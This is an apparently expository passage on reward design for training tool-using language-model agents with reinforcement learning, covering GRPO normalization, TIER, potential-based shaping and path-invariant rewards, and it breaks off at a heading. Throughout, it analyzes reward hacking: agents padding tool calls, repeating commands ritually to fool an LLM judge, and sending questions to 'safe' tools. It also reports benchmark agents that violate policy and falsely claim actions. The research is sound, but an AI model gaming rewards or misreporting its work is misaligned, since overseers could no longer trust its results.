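An agent receives an execution reward whenever a call runs without an error. Suppose this reward is 0.1 per call, and a correct answer earns 1. An agent that answers the flight question correctly with two calls earns 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. An agent that looks up the same booking thirteen times and then gives a wrong answer earns 13 × 0.1 = 1.3.

If a group contains these two attempts and two ordinary failures that made two calls each, the rewards are 1.2, 1.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the advantages are +0.90, +1.09, −1.00 and −1.00. Training therefore reinforces the thirteen lookups more strongly than the correct solution.

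A smaller bonus only partly solves this. At 0.01 per call, the pointless strategy would need 103 calls to win, and most systems stop an agent long before that. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the reduction when every attempt at a task has the same outcome. For example, four failed attempts with one, two, two and three calls get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. On tasks the agent always fails or always solves, training therefore responds only to the number of calls.

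In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention earlier systems that reward agents for the fraction of their tool calls that succeed. This removes the incentive to make many calls, but an agent can earn the full reward with one safe call and risks lowering its reward if it tries a harder one.

Penalizing tool calls has the opposite fault, because it can discourage useful ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each call subtracts 0.1. An agent that looks up the booking and then the weather answers correctly 75 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. If the traveller usually goes to Lisbon, an agent that skips the booking lookup and requests Lisbon's weather might be right 70 per cent of the time. Its expected reward would be higher, at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, even though it is less accurate.

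### Paying only when the result is correct

One repair is to pay the step reward only if the final result is correct. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, use it to train a model that judges which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it decides. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}},$$

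where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the final judgement is correct, $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards choosing the appropriate search tool, and the sign function is 1 only if $R_{\text{EM}}$ is positive. With the same condition on the execution reward above, the thirteen pointless lookups would earn nothing.

When Hu and colleagues removed the condition, the model searched excessively in both training and evaluation. They attribute this to the reward it still received for tool choice when its judgement was wrong. When they removed the tool reward altogether, the model avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between tool reward weights of 0.5 and 1.

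Under this condition, a group in which every attempt fails again has identical rewards, and that is where a step reward would have been most useful. The agent can also still increase its reward by adding unnecessary calls to a successful attempt. At 0.1 per call, a correct answer after thirteen calls earns 2.3, compared with 1.2 for the two-call solution.

Giving the bonus once per trajectory prevents that padding, but it doesn't ensure that the agent uses tools sensibly. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about the positions of objects in photographs and can zoom in on parts of the image. One version of the reward added a fixed bonus if the answer was correct and the agent had zoomed in at least once. Tool use rose from about 20 per cent of attempts to 100 per cent. Accuracy reached 59.9 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for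 an agent rewarded only for correct answers, which had almost stopped zooming in by the end of training.

The extra zooming showed the agent little that was new. Midway through training, the agent with the bonus selected about three times as many image regions per question as the one without, but the regions overlapped one another just as much. On a separate test of depth perception, accuracy fell from 77.6 per cent before training to 74.5 with the bonus and 76.7 without it. Zooming did have some value, since an agent that could never zoom in reached only 58.1 per cent on the main test. The best result on that test, 62.9 per cent, came from adding a term to the training objective that keeps the model's outputs varied, and that agent too had nearly stopped using the tool by the end. Kim and colleagues conclude that varied exploration during training matters more than frequent tool use. They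 found the same ranking of the three methods on questions about medical images, with a different agent and a wider set of tools.

The way GRPO normalizes rewards within a group may explain why a bonus restricted to correct answers still pushed tool use to 100 per cent. In a group of eight correct answers, two of which used the tool, all eight earn the same reward without the bonus, so the group has no effect on training. With the bonus, the two that used the tool get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, however small the bonus is. Such groups become more common as the agent gets better at the task, and each one trains the agent to use the tool whether or not the tool helped.

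### Balancing progress against the number of calls

A designer can also reward progress and charge for calls at the same time. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, divide each training task into $n$ sub-questions with known answers. If the agent solves $\hat n$ of them with $c$ tool calls, its recall is $r = \hat n/n$ and its precision is $p = \hat n/c$. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, known as the F1 score:

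$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r} = \frac{2\hat n}{n+c}.$$

(The original adds a tiny constant to $c$ to avoid division by zero.) The flight question has two sub-questions, the destination and the weather there. Solving both with two calls earns 1, solving both with thirteen calls earns 4/15 ≈ 0.27, and making thirteen calls that solve neither earns 0.

The simplified form shows when another call is worth making. Suppose the call has a probability $q$ of solving a new sub-question. It raises the expected reward if

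$$\frac{\hat n+q}{n+c+1} > \frac{\hat n}{n+c}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{\hat n}{n+c},$$

which is half the F1 score so far. An agent that has solved nothing should try anything with a chance of working, and an agent that has done well should be more selective. If the reward were recall alone, any call with the slightest chance would be worth making, because calls would cost nothing. If it were precision alone, a call would have to be more likely to succeed than the agent's average call so far. An agent whose calls had all succeeded would do best to stop, even with most of the task left.

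Tian and colleagues tried all three rewards with the same starting model, data and settings. With recall alone, trajectories quickly grew longer as the agent made more calls, until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply and training collapsed later. The F1 reward kept both trajectory length and training stable. The recall reward did not reward calls in themselves, but the lack of a penalty for making them was enough to produce runaway tool use.

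The F1 reward was part of a larger recipe that also mixed irrelevant tools into the agent's tool list. Reinforcement learning with this recipe raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 48.5 to 58.1 per cent on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and a 32-billion-parameter model from 52.1 to 64.3. Performance was worse without the irrelevant tools, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the agent having too little reason to be selective.

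The F1 reward needs sub-questions with known answers, so it suits tasks built for training. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of calls, so it penalizes reading a file to confirm a result as much as carelessly repeating a call.

### Ritual repetition and penalties

Sub-tasks that a program can check are harder to define in open-ended work such as software repair. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) have the agent first write a plan for each task. They translate the plan into stages with formal completion conditions. The agent earns +1 for a stage if it meets the conditions and −1 if not. Programs check some conditions, and a language model judges those that depend on meaning.

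The agent learned to deceive this judge with what Wang, Friedland and colleagues call ritualistic behaviour. For example, if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the repair, an agent can appear to have done this by running the same test command several times without changing the code. In training, the rituals included commands that only print text and repeated commands that only read files.

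The fix adds a third score to each step, alongside the outcome and stage rewards. A program gives −1 to a step that matches any pattern on a list of suspicious ones, such as immediate repetition or a command with no effect, and 0 to every other step. Since this score is never positive, the agent can't gain from it by making more calls. A flagged step receives a total of −1 or lower even in a successful trajectory.

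The other weights make the outcome count for more than the stage rewards. Success is worth +1 and failure −1. A stage reward adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful trajectory and 0.2 in a failed one. An unflagged step in a successful trajectory therefore gets at least 0.5, while a step in a failed trajectory gets at most −0.8. The stage and penalty scores apply only in groups where no attempt succeeded or at least 75 per cent did. The outcome reward gives the least stable guidance in these groups.

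To test the penalty, Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the model solved 44.0 per cent before training, 49.4 per cent after training without the penalty, and 56.0 per cent after training with it. The model trained without the penalty repeated commands 66.8 per cent more often than before training and made 18.7 per cent more tool calls than the model trained with it. Its higher score than before training shows that the stage rewards improved its performance even while it was exploiting them.

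A penalty of this kind works only for the patterns on its list, so an agent could escape a check for repetition by varying its pointless commands enough. A broad list risks penalizing useful commands, since running the same test twice is sometimes the right way to find out whether a failure is intermittent.

### The case for a plain success reward

Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue against rewarding intermediate steps at all. They train customer-service agents on tasks from *τ-bench*, with a language model playing the customer, and give a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They think complicated rewards can discourage an agent from trying things out. With a success reward, the agent can use any conversation and any order of tool calls that leads to the right result. It also can't earn reward by writing well-formed but useless calls, since correct syntax alone earns nothing.

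The cases above support the last point. Excessive searching, constant zooming and ritual repetition all came from rewards for something other than the final result, and the runaway tool use in *ASTRA* came from partial credit. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) supports the point differently. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small controller to choose the model's next operation, such as retrieving information, drafting, checking or submitting. The reward depends only on the quality of the final result. The controller learned to check more often before submitting, and it raised scores by 10.0 points on coding tasks and 18.2 on tasks adapted from *τ-bench*. In six other settings, scores changed by between −1.3 and +13.2 points. Requiring a check before every submission changed scores by between −2.3 and +0.3 points. Checking helped when the controller had learned when to check,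 which a fixed bonus for checking would not have taught it.

But a success reward can teach an agent only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Zhao and colleagues first trained their models to imitate about 2,000 example conversations, so the models knew the format and basic tool use before reinforcement learning began. Their largest model then completed 67.3 per cent of the retail tasks in the successor to *τ-bench*. This shows that a success reward can work after imitation, but not that step rewards would have done worse. The model that Kulkarni and colleagues trained almost never solved two-call tasks when it was rewarded only for format and the answer. The judge that Hu and colleagues trained stopped searching when it had no tool reward.

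Simplifying the reward can also leave required behavior unchecked. Zhao and colleagues dropped the *τ-bench* check on what the agent tells the customer because it interfered with learning correct tool use. With this change, an agent that processes a refund without mentioning the required amount gets the full reward.

On this evidence, a success reward is harder to exploit through tool calls than step rewards are, if the check for success is sound. It is the better default for a model that already succeeds on some attempts. If nearly every attempt fails, training needs some intermediate signal, either from worked examples before reinforcement learning or from step rewards during it.

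### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding one form of step reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. The added reward for a step is the change in potential, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

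Take $\gamma = 1$ and a trajectory that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H$. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. These pairs cancel, and only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Yi and Song prove this version for tasks of limited length. The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ becomes

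$$J_\Phi(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The agent cannot influence the starting state, so the last term is the same for every policy and does not change which policy is best. The discounted sum cancels in the same way when $\gamma$ is below 1.

For the flight question, let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has the flight record, 0.8 once it also has the right forecast, and 0 after the final answer. The table shows the total reward for each turn, including 1 for a correct answer.

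| Turn | Correct attempt | Attempt that asks about London |
|---|---|---|
| Flight lookup | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Weather query | +0.3 | 0 |
| Final answer | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The useful lookup earns a reward immediately in both attempts, but the failed attempt loses that reward at the end. Looking up the flight again leaves the potential at 0.5 and earns nothing. More generally, an agent that returns to an earlier state gains nothing from the loop, because it loses any reward it earned from raising the potential when the potential falls again. This works only if the potential depends on what the agent has established. If the potential rose with the number of calls, repeated lookups would keep earning rewards until those rewards were subtracted at the final answer.

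The final potential must be zero because the agent can influence where it ends. If the failed attempt kept its 0.5, the agent might prefer a policy that reliably finds the flight record over one that answers the question more often. A one-time bonus for the lookup has the same problem. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that such a bonus doesn't accumulate like a reward given at every step, but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers.

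They also show that rewards without the guarantee can be very effective. In one of their tasks, an agent in a simulated grid has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Trained with PPO and rewarded only for reaching the goal, it succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time. With intermediate rewards that a language model wrote and revised after short training runs, it succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time. The guarantee is also limited, because it only ensures that the best policy for the original reward stays the best, even if that policy relies on an exploit. If the outcome check accepts a lucky guess about Lisbon, it will still do so after shaping.

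### Why shaping cancels in GRPO

The property that makes shaping safe also makes it useless in plain GRPO. All the trajectories in a group start from the same question and the same initial environment, so they share $s_0$. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, shaping changes each trajectory's reward from $r_i$ to $r_i - \Phi(s_0)$. The group mean $\bar r$ falls by the same amount and the standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same, so the advantage is

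$$\frac{\bigl(r_i-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)-\bigl(\bar r-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)}{\sigma} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

exactly as before. A group in which every attempt fails still has no effect on training, however much progress some of the attempts made.

Applying the discount factor inconsistently can make the problem worse. If a designer computes each step's term with $\gamma = 0.99$ but adds the terms up without discounting them, they don't fully cancel and leave a remainder of $-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\Phi(s_t)$. An agent that spends twenty turns at a potential of 0.5 loses 0.1. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO would magnify such differences into full-sized advantages and penalise the attempts that made the most progress.

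Shaping can help if the training procedure computes an advantage for each turn. In the worked GRPO example, three of the four attempts began with the flight lookup and one guessed Paris. The changes in potential on the first turn are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Comparing only these gives each lookup an advantage of +0.58 and the guess −1.73, so the lookup now gets credit even in the attempts that later failed.

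This is PPO's calculation with a potential chosen by the designer in place of the learned value function, so the result again depends on how many later rewards the score includes. If it includes all of them, the terms cancel and leave $R-\Phi(s_t)$, where $R$ is the outcome reward. For the first turn this is $R-\Phi(s_0)$, so the lookup gets no credit of its own. To give it credit, the score has to include only near-term rewards. The guarantee about the best policy then no longer applies, because the agent may learn to raise the potential on the next turn even if that makes the final result worse. How well this works depends on how accurately the potential measures progress.

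## Rewards that treat all valid paths alike

Most tasks that need several tool calls have more than one correct solution. A *path-invariant reward* gives every valid way of completing a task the same score. A plain outcome reward does this because it depends only on the final result, but it also gives every failure the same score. The aim is to score failures differently from one another while still scoring all correct solutions equally. Most of the step rewards described so far don't achieve this. A bonus for each successful call gives longer solutions higher scores, the F1 reward in *ASTRA* gives shorter ones higher scores, and a matching reward gives the highest score to the solution someone wrote in advance.

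Path invariance is different from policy invariance, the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. If copying a reference trajectory is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after shaping. Path invariance concerns only the scores of correct solutions, so a path-invariant reward can still change which policy is best through the scores it gives to failures. Suppose every correct solution scores 1, and a wrong answer scores 0.5 if all the calls ran and 0 otherwise. An agent whose calls always run, and whose answer is right half the time, has an expected reward of 0.75. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time, but makes a failing call whenever it is wrong, has an expected reward of only 0.7.

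### How matching punishes a correct reordering

Suppose the traveller in the flight question also wants the exchange rate for the local currency. The agent now needs three calls:

```
get_next_flight(passenger="user")
get_weather(city="Lisbon", date="12 December")
get_exchange_rate(base="GBP", target="EUR")
```

The last two calls depend on the destination but not on each other, so the agent can make them in either order, but a reference trajectory has to list them in one order. Qian and colleagues trained on single steps and compared each output with the reference call for that step. If the weather call comes right after the flight lookup in the reference, four outputs sampled at that point might score as follows under their matching reward.

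| Agent's next call | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, Lisbon, "12 December" | 4 | +0.76 |
| Weather, Lisbon, "12 December" | 4 | +0.76 |
| Weather, London, "12 December" | 2.5 | +0.15 |
| Exchange rate, pounds to euros | −2 | −1.68 |

The exchange-rate lookup is correct and necessary, but it gets the same reward as a pointless second flight lookup. The query about the wrong city gets a positive advantage.

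If the agent writes all its calls in one output, the matching program pairs them in whatever way scores best, so order alone doesn't lower the score. Order can still matter when one call refers to another's result by position. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a request for Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2. The agent finds the restaurants, then filters them by cuisine and by rating, and the two filters give the same list in either order. But swapping them changes which earlier result each filter takes as its input. The reference has three calls and five arguments, so the highest match total is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. In the swapped version, two argument values differ from the reference, so it scores 7 and earns a reward of 2.67 out of 4. A solution in the reference order with a threshold of 4.5 instead of 4.2 gets only one value wrong and earns 3.33, even though it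 may return the wrong restaurants.

The number of valid solutions grows quickly with the number of steps, so it is hard to list them all and score the agent against the closest match. Three independent lookups can be done in six orders and five in 120, before counting different tools that do the same job.

### How TIER scores a sequence of calls

TIER, the reward that Kulkarni and colleagues propose, needs no reference trajectory. It does need the expected answer and a *schema* for each tool, which is a declaration of the tool's name, its arguments and their types. The reward is a sum of four parts,

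$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{exec}} + R_{\text{answer}},$$

which the training program divides by 10 to give a number between 0 and 1.

| Part | Maximum | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The parser can read the whole sequence of calls; if not, the total is 0 |
| Schema | 3 | One point each for valid tool names, correct arguments and correct data types |
| Execution | 1 | Every call runs without an error |
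| Answer | 5 | The final output matches the expected answer |

A single unknown tool name forfeits all three schema points because the verifier has no schema to check that call against. Arguments and types each earn partial credit, calculated as $\max(0,\ 1-0.25\,p)$, where $p$ is the number of mismatches across all calls.

Here is how some attempts at the extended flight question would score.

| Attempt | Format | Schema | Execution | Answer | Total |
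|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, weather, exchange rate; correct answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Flight, exchange rate, weather; correct answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Valid calls, but about London; wrong answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Weather call omits a required date and fails | 1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| One call names a tool that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answer, but one unneeded call fails | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

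Both orders get full marks, and the failures get different scores. The number of calls doesn't affect the score, so an agent that looks up the booking thirteen times and then answers wrongly gets 5, the same score it would get after one lookup.

The execution point is all-or-nothing because later calls depend on earlier ones. If the flight lookup fails, the agent has no city to ask about, and Kulkarni and colleagues argue that rewarding the fraction of successful calls would give credit for work that produced nothing usable. The drawback is that a six-call sequence that fails at the last call earns no more for execution than one that fails at the first.

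Half the points are for the answer because giving it less weight led to reward hacking. The model learned to earn the points for writing valid calls that ran, even when its answers were wrong, and it stopped improving before the reward for correct answers could take effect.

As the last row of the table shows, TIER treats correct solutions alike only if every call in them succeeds. Suppose one weather service is down and the agent gets the forecast from another. The answer is right, and trying a second service was sensible, but the attempt scores 9 instead of 10. If the other seven attempts in its group score 10, plain GRPO magnifies the lost point into an advantage of −2.65. An agent that works turn by turn will often have to recover from errors, so a designer who used TIER for such an agent would probably want to avoid penalizing failed calls that the agent later recovers from.

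### Results on DepthBench

To test the reward, Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench, a set of 1,710 questions and 163 working tools. Questions range from depth 0, where no available tool can help and the model should make no call, to depth 6, which takes six calls. Some questions require a chain of calls, each using the previous result. In others, several independent calls feed one final call, or one result feeds several later calls. The test questions use tools that do not appear in training, and the list of available tools includes decoys with similar schemas.

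Three training runs started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, and differed only in the reward. The outcome reward checked the format and the final answer. The table also shows the untrained model with and without three worked examples in its prompt.

| Depth | Untrained (%) | Three examples (%) | Outcome reward (%) | ToolRL reward (%) | TIER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 92.2 | 98.0 |
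| 1 | 48.5 | 85.3 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 97.9 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 93.3 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Overall | 35.5 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 67.5 | 98.6 |

TIER's lead is very large at every depth of 2 or more. The model trained with either of the other rewards did worse overall than the untrained model given three examples in its prompt, so training with a poor reward can be less effective than improving the prompt.

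The true success rates on the deepest questions are uncertain because there seem to be so few of these questions. The percentages and overall averages fit a test set with about 480 one-call questions and only ten questions each at depths 5 and 6. A score of 90 per cent at either depth would then mean nine correct answers out of ten, which is still clearly better than none out of ten.

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward removed, sharing out the missing weight among the rest.

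| Reward | Depth 1 (%) | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 3 (%) | Depth 4 (%) | Depths 5 and 6 (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| With execution, no schema | 87.3 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| With schema, no execution | 95.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 71.3 |
| All four parts | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 98.6 |

Adding the execution reward without the schema checks lowered overall accuracy. We can see from the training logs that the model had learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, which earned the execution reward while the answers were wrong. Weighting the answer heavily was not enough to prevent this.

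Performance jumps from almost nothing to almost perfect when execution, the last part, is added to the reward. This is surprising because execution is worth only one point in ten. One possible reason appears in a separate comparison of training algorithms. With the full reward, plain GRPO stayed at a reward of about 0.72 to 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400. If success depends on a sudden rise like this, a single unlucky run can make a working reward look like a failed one. Repeated runs of each version would show how much of the gap is due to luck. The full reward worked with all three algorithms tested, with overall scores of 93.2, 97.2 and 98.6 per cent.

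### How much of the gain comes from path invariance?

Kulkarni and colleagues blame ToolRL's failure on its penalty for valid alternatives. The reordered calls show that this penalty exists, but it can't explain most of the result. A two-call chain like the original flight question has only one possible order, and the model trained with ToolRL's reward already failed 85 per cent of the questions at depth 2. The two rewards also differ in other ways, since TIER runs the calls and gives half its points for the answer, while ToolRL's reward only compares the calls with the reference.

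Path invariance is not sufficient either. The outcome reward is path-invariant but does worst of all on deep questions, and the two reduced versions of TIER also collapse, though they use no reference trajectories. A cleaner test would keep all four parts of TIER and add a penalty for departing from a reference order. Without that test, the results support TIER as a whole but don't show how much path invariance contributes.

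The advantage shrinks on other benchmarks. For the Berkeley leaderboard, BFCL, the models trained on 1,240 DepthBench examples.

| Training | Overall (%) | Multi-turn (%) | Correctly made no call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 33.4 | 79.1 |
| Imitation of examples | 61.5 | 19.3 | 90.3 |
| Outcome reward | 66.3 | 34.0 | 83.6 |
| ToolRL reward | 37.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| TIER | 68.9 | 39.1 | 87.7 |

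TIER beat the outcome reward by 2.6 points overall and 5.1 on multi-turn tasks. The model trained with ToolRL's reward called a tool in almost every case where it should not have called one. Qian and colleagues used the same reward with different training data and improved all four of their models on BFCL, so this failure is not typical of the reward.

The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice between TIER and the outcome reward. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained with TIER on adapted versions of two much larger collections, with about 10,000 and 60,000 examples, the multi-turn scores were only 24.1 and 21.2 per cent respectively. In the larger collection, the recorded solutions often contradicted the tools' schemas, so the reward penalised calls that followed them.

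On NestFUL, which tests nested calls, the TIER model scored 68.4 per cent and the ToolRL model 47.6. With three examples in the prompt, the TIER model reached 75 per cent, while GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 each scored 60. NestFUL accepts only solutions that match the reference exactly, so it is not path-invariant and may undercount every model's correct solutions.

All these results come from one model size and one fixed set of weights. Because the model wrote all its calls at once, it never learned to respond to unexpected results. The DepthBench tools are also deterministic, unlike real ones. If each call to a working service has a 5 per cent chance of failing at random, a correct six-call sequence fails 26 per cent of the time, since $1-0.95^6 \approx 0.26$. It then loses the execution point and probably the five points for the answer. The method also assumes that the agent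 can try calls cheaply and safely during training, which is not true of a tool that sends payments.

### Comparing final states

A designer can instead ignore the calls and check what they changed. If the agent has to move one file and delete another, the verifier can compare the final file system with the one a correct solution produces. The reward is then the same whichever operation comes first. *τ-bench* compares databases in this way.

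Many calls change nothing, which is a weakness of checking the final state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and only writing alters the environment. The flight question needs no writing. An agent that looks up the booking, one that guesses Paris and one that does nothing all leave the airline's database unchanged, so this check would pass all three.

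Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, therefore require the essential calls as well. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{state}} \cdot R_{\text{action}}.$$

$R_{\text{state}}$ is 1 if the final state equals the one produced by the reference calls. $R_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if every essential call in the reference appears somewhere in the trajectory with the same arguments. Their example is a request to move `report.csv` to an archive folder and delete `temp.log`. An agent that deletes the log before moving the report gets 1. One that does both and then creates a new `temp.log` gets 0 because the final state is wrong, and one that only moves the report also gets 0.

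This reward doesn't depend on order, but it isn't fully path-invariant. An agent that copies the report to the archive and then deletes the original leaves the right files in the right places, but gets 0 because it never called the move command. An agent that found the flight through a different booking tool from the one in the reference would also get 0. The reward also doesn't limit extra reading, so an agent could cover the essential lookups by trying everything. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains agents on live tools, notes that rewarding coverage alone encourages extra calls, and adds a penalty for making many more calls than the reference.

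Zhong and colleagues used this reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model in two ways. Ordinary imitation and GRPO reached 48.8 per cent on a set of 80 multi-turn BFCL tasks, while a modified method reached 85.0 per cent. The gain came from first teaching the model to produce good or bad trajectories on request. During later training, the model was prompted for a mixture of the two so that the attempts in a group would earn different rewards.

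Direct evidence about the reward comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, a system that builds simulated tools and training tasks automatically. They argue that neither a reference trajectory nor the final state can settle whether an agent used its tools correctly. Independent lookups can come in any order, and an argument such as the maximum number of search results can take many acceptable values. They combine the two checks:

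$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the calls match the reference, ignoring arguments whose values don't matter. $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final states, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises unnecessarily long sequences. Xu and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and measured accuracy on BFCL. Equal weights gave the highest accuracy, 41.4 per cent. Using only the state or only the reference was less accurate.

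With equal weights, this compromise still gives half the total reward to an agent that guesses the answer to the flight question, because the database is unchanged. A correct solution that departs from the reference loses part of the other half. For questions that only need reading, checking the answer works better than checking the state, provided that someone knows the right answer. When a task combines reading and writing, the designer can check both, as *τ-bench* does.

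### When the path should matter

Path invariance treats two routes to the same result as equally good, even when one is worse. An agent could find the traveller's destination by reading a colleague's booking for the same trip. It might use a paid service when a free one would do, or skip an identity check that company policy requires. It could also cancel and rebook a flight, which may restore the same database record but risks losing the traveller's seat in between.

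Such cases are common in customer service. Cao and colleagues examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that *τ-bench* had scored as successes. Depending on the model and domain, 27 to 78 per cent of them contained a violation, such as an action against policy, a false statement about the rules or a false claim by the agent to have done something. The models solved 18 to 58 per cent of tasks on all four attempts by the original scoring, but only 2 to 24 per cent when runs with violations counted as failures. GPT-5 judged the violations, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy, though the researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand.

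Some violations are more serious than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on the successor to *τ-bench*. The most common violation, accounting for 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using a calculator tool as required, though its answers may well have been correct. A reward that penalised all of these as heavily as an unauthorised refund would mostly discourage breaches of form.

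A designer can address the objection without returning to reference trajectories by defining a valid path as one that reaches the right result and breaks no rule, then treating all such paths alike. The verifier then has to read the trajectory, but only to look for violations. For the flight question, a rule might require the agent to confirm the traveller's identity before opening the booking, but allow it to check the weather and the exchange rate in either order.

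### Rewarding compliance with written rules

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, provide a language for writing such rules. It builds on linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must happen before, after or at some point during a sequence of events. For example,

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

requires that after every call to a search tool, the agent eventually calls a citation tool. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some later point". Other rules can forbid a tool, limit the number of calls or require every name and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. A program checks each rule against the finished trajectory, without a language model as judge. If rule $i$ has weight $w_i$, the compliance score is

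$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{broken}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the flight task has three rules: confirm the traveller's identity first (weight 3), do not open anyone else's booking (weight 2), and take every figure from a tool result (weight 1). An agent that skips the identity check but follows the other two rules scores $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

For training, Elkoussy and Perez give half the weight to this score, a quarter to the correct answer and a quarter to similarity with a reference trajectory. The similarity term makes the reward depend on the path even among compliant trajectories. It equals $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Swapping two neighbouring calls to different tools takes two edits, which cuts the similarity term from 1 to 0.14 and the total reward by about 0.22. Their training program also derives the rules from the reference,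 including rules about the overall order of calls.

The order rules may therefore mark harmless differences as violations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of seven untrained models tested, gave the right answer 94.4 per cent of the time but satisfied only 15.3 per cent of the checks on overall order. The tools in this benchmark do simple arithmetic, so some of the trajectories that failed these checks may have been valid reorderings. A rule that comes from a policy has a reason behind it, but a rule taken from one worked solution may enforce an order that was accidental.

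With training, a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two kinds of procedure it had not trained on rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent, and its average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80. With unfamiliar tool names, accuracy rose from 23.1 to 61.5 per cent. These comparisons are with the untrained model, so they don't show how much the compliance score contributed beyond the rewards for the answer and for similarity.

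A weighted average also lets an agent break one requirement to meet another. In the invented flight task, breaking the rule with weight 1 lowers the total reward by $0.5 \times 1/6 \approx 0.08$. A correct answer adds about 0.23 more than a well-formatted wrong one, which earns a tenth of the credit. If inventing a figure is the easiest way to get the answer right, the agent gains by breaking the rule. Cao and colleagues avoid this in their evaluation by disqualifying any run with a violation.

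The same rules can also check each call before it runs and block it. When a call would have irreversible effects, this is a better safeguard than a reward given at the end of the run. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the model repeat it, average compliance rose in five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations worked less well, because it left the model no chance to recover.

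### When a forbidden route pays more

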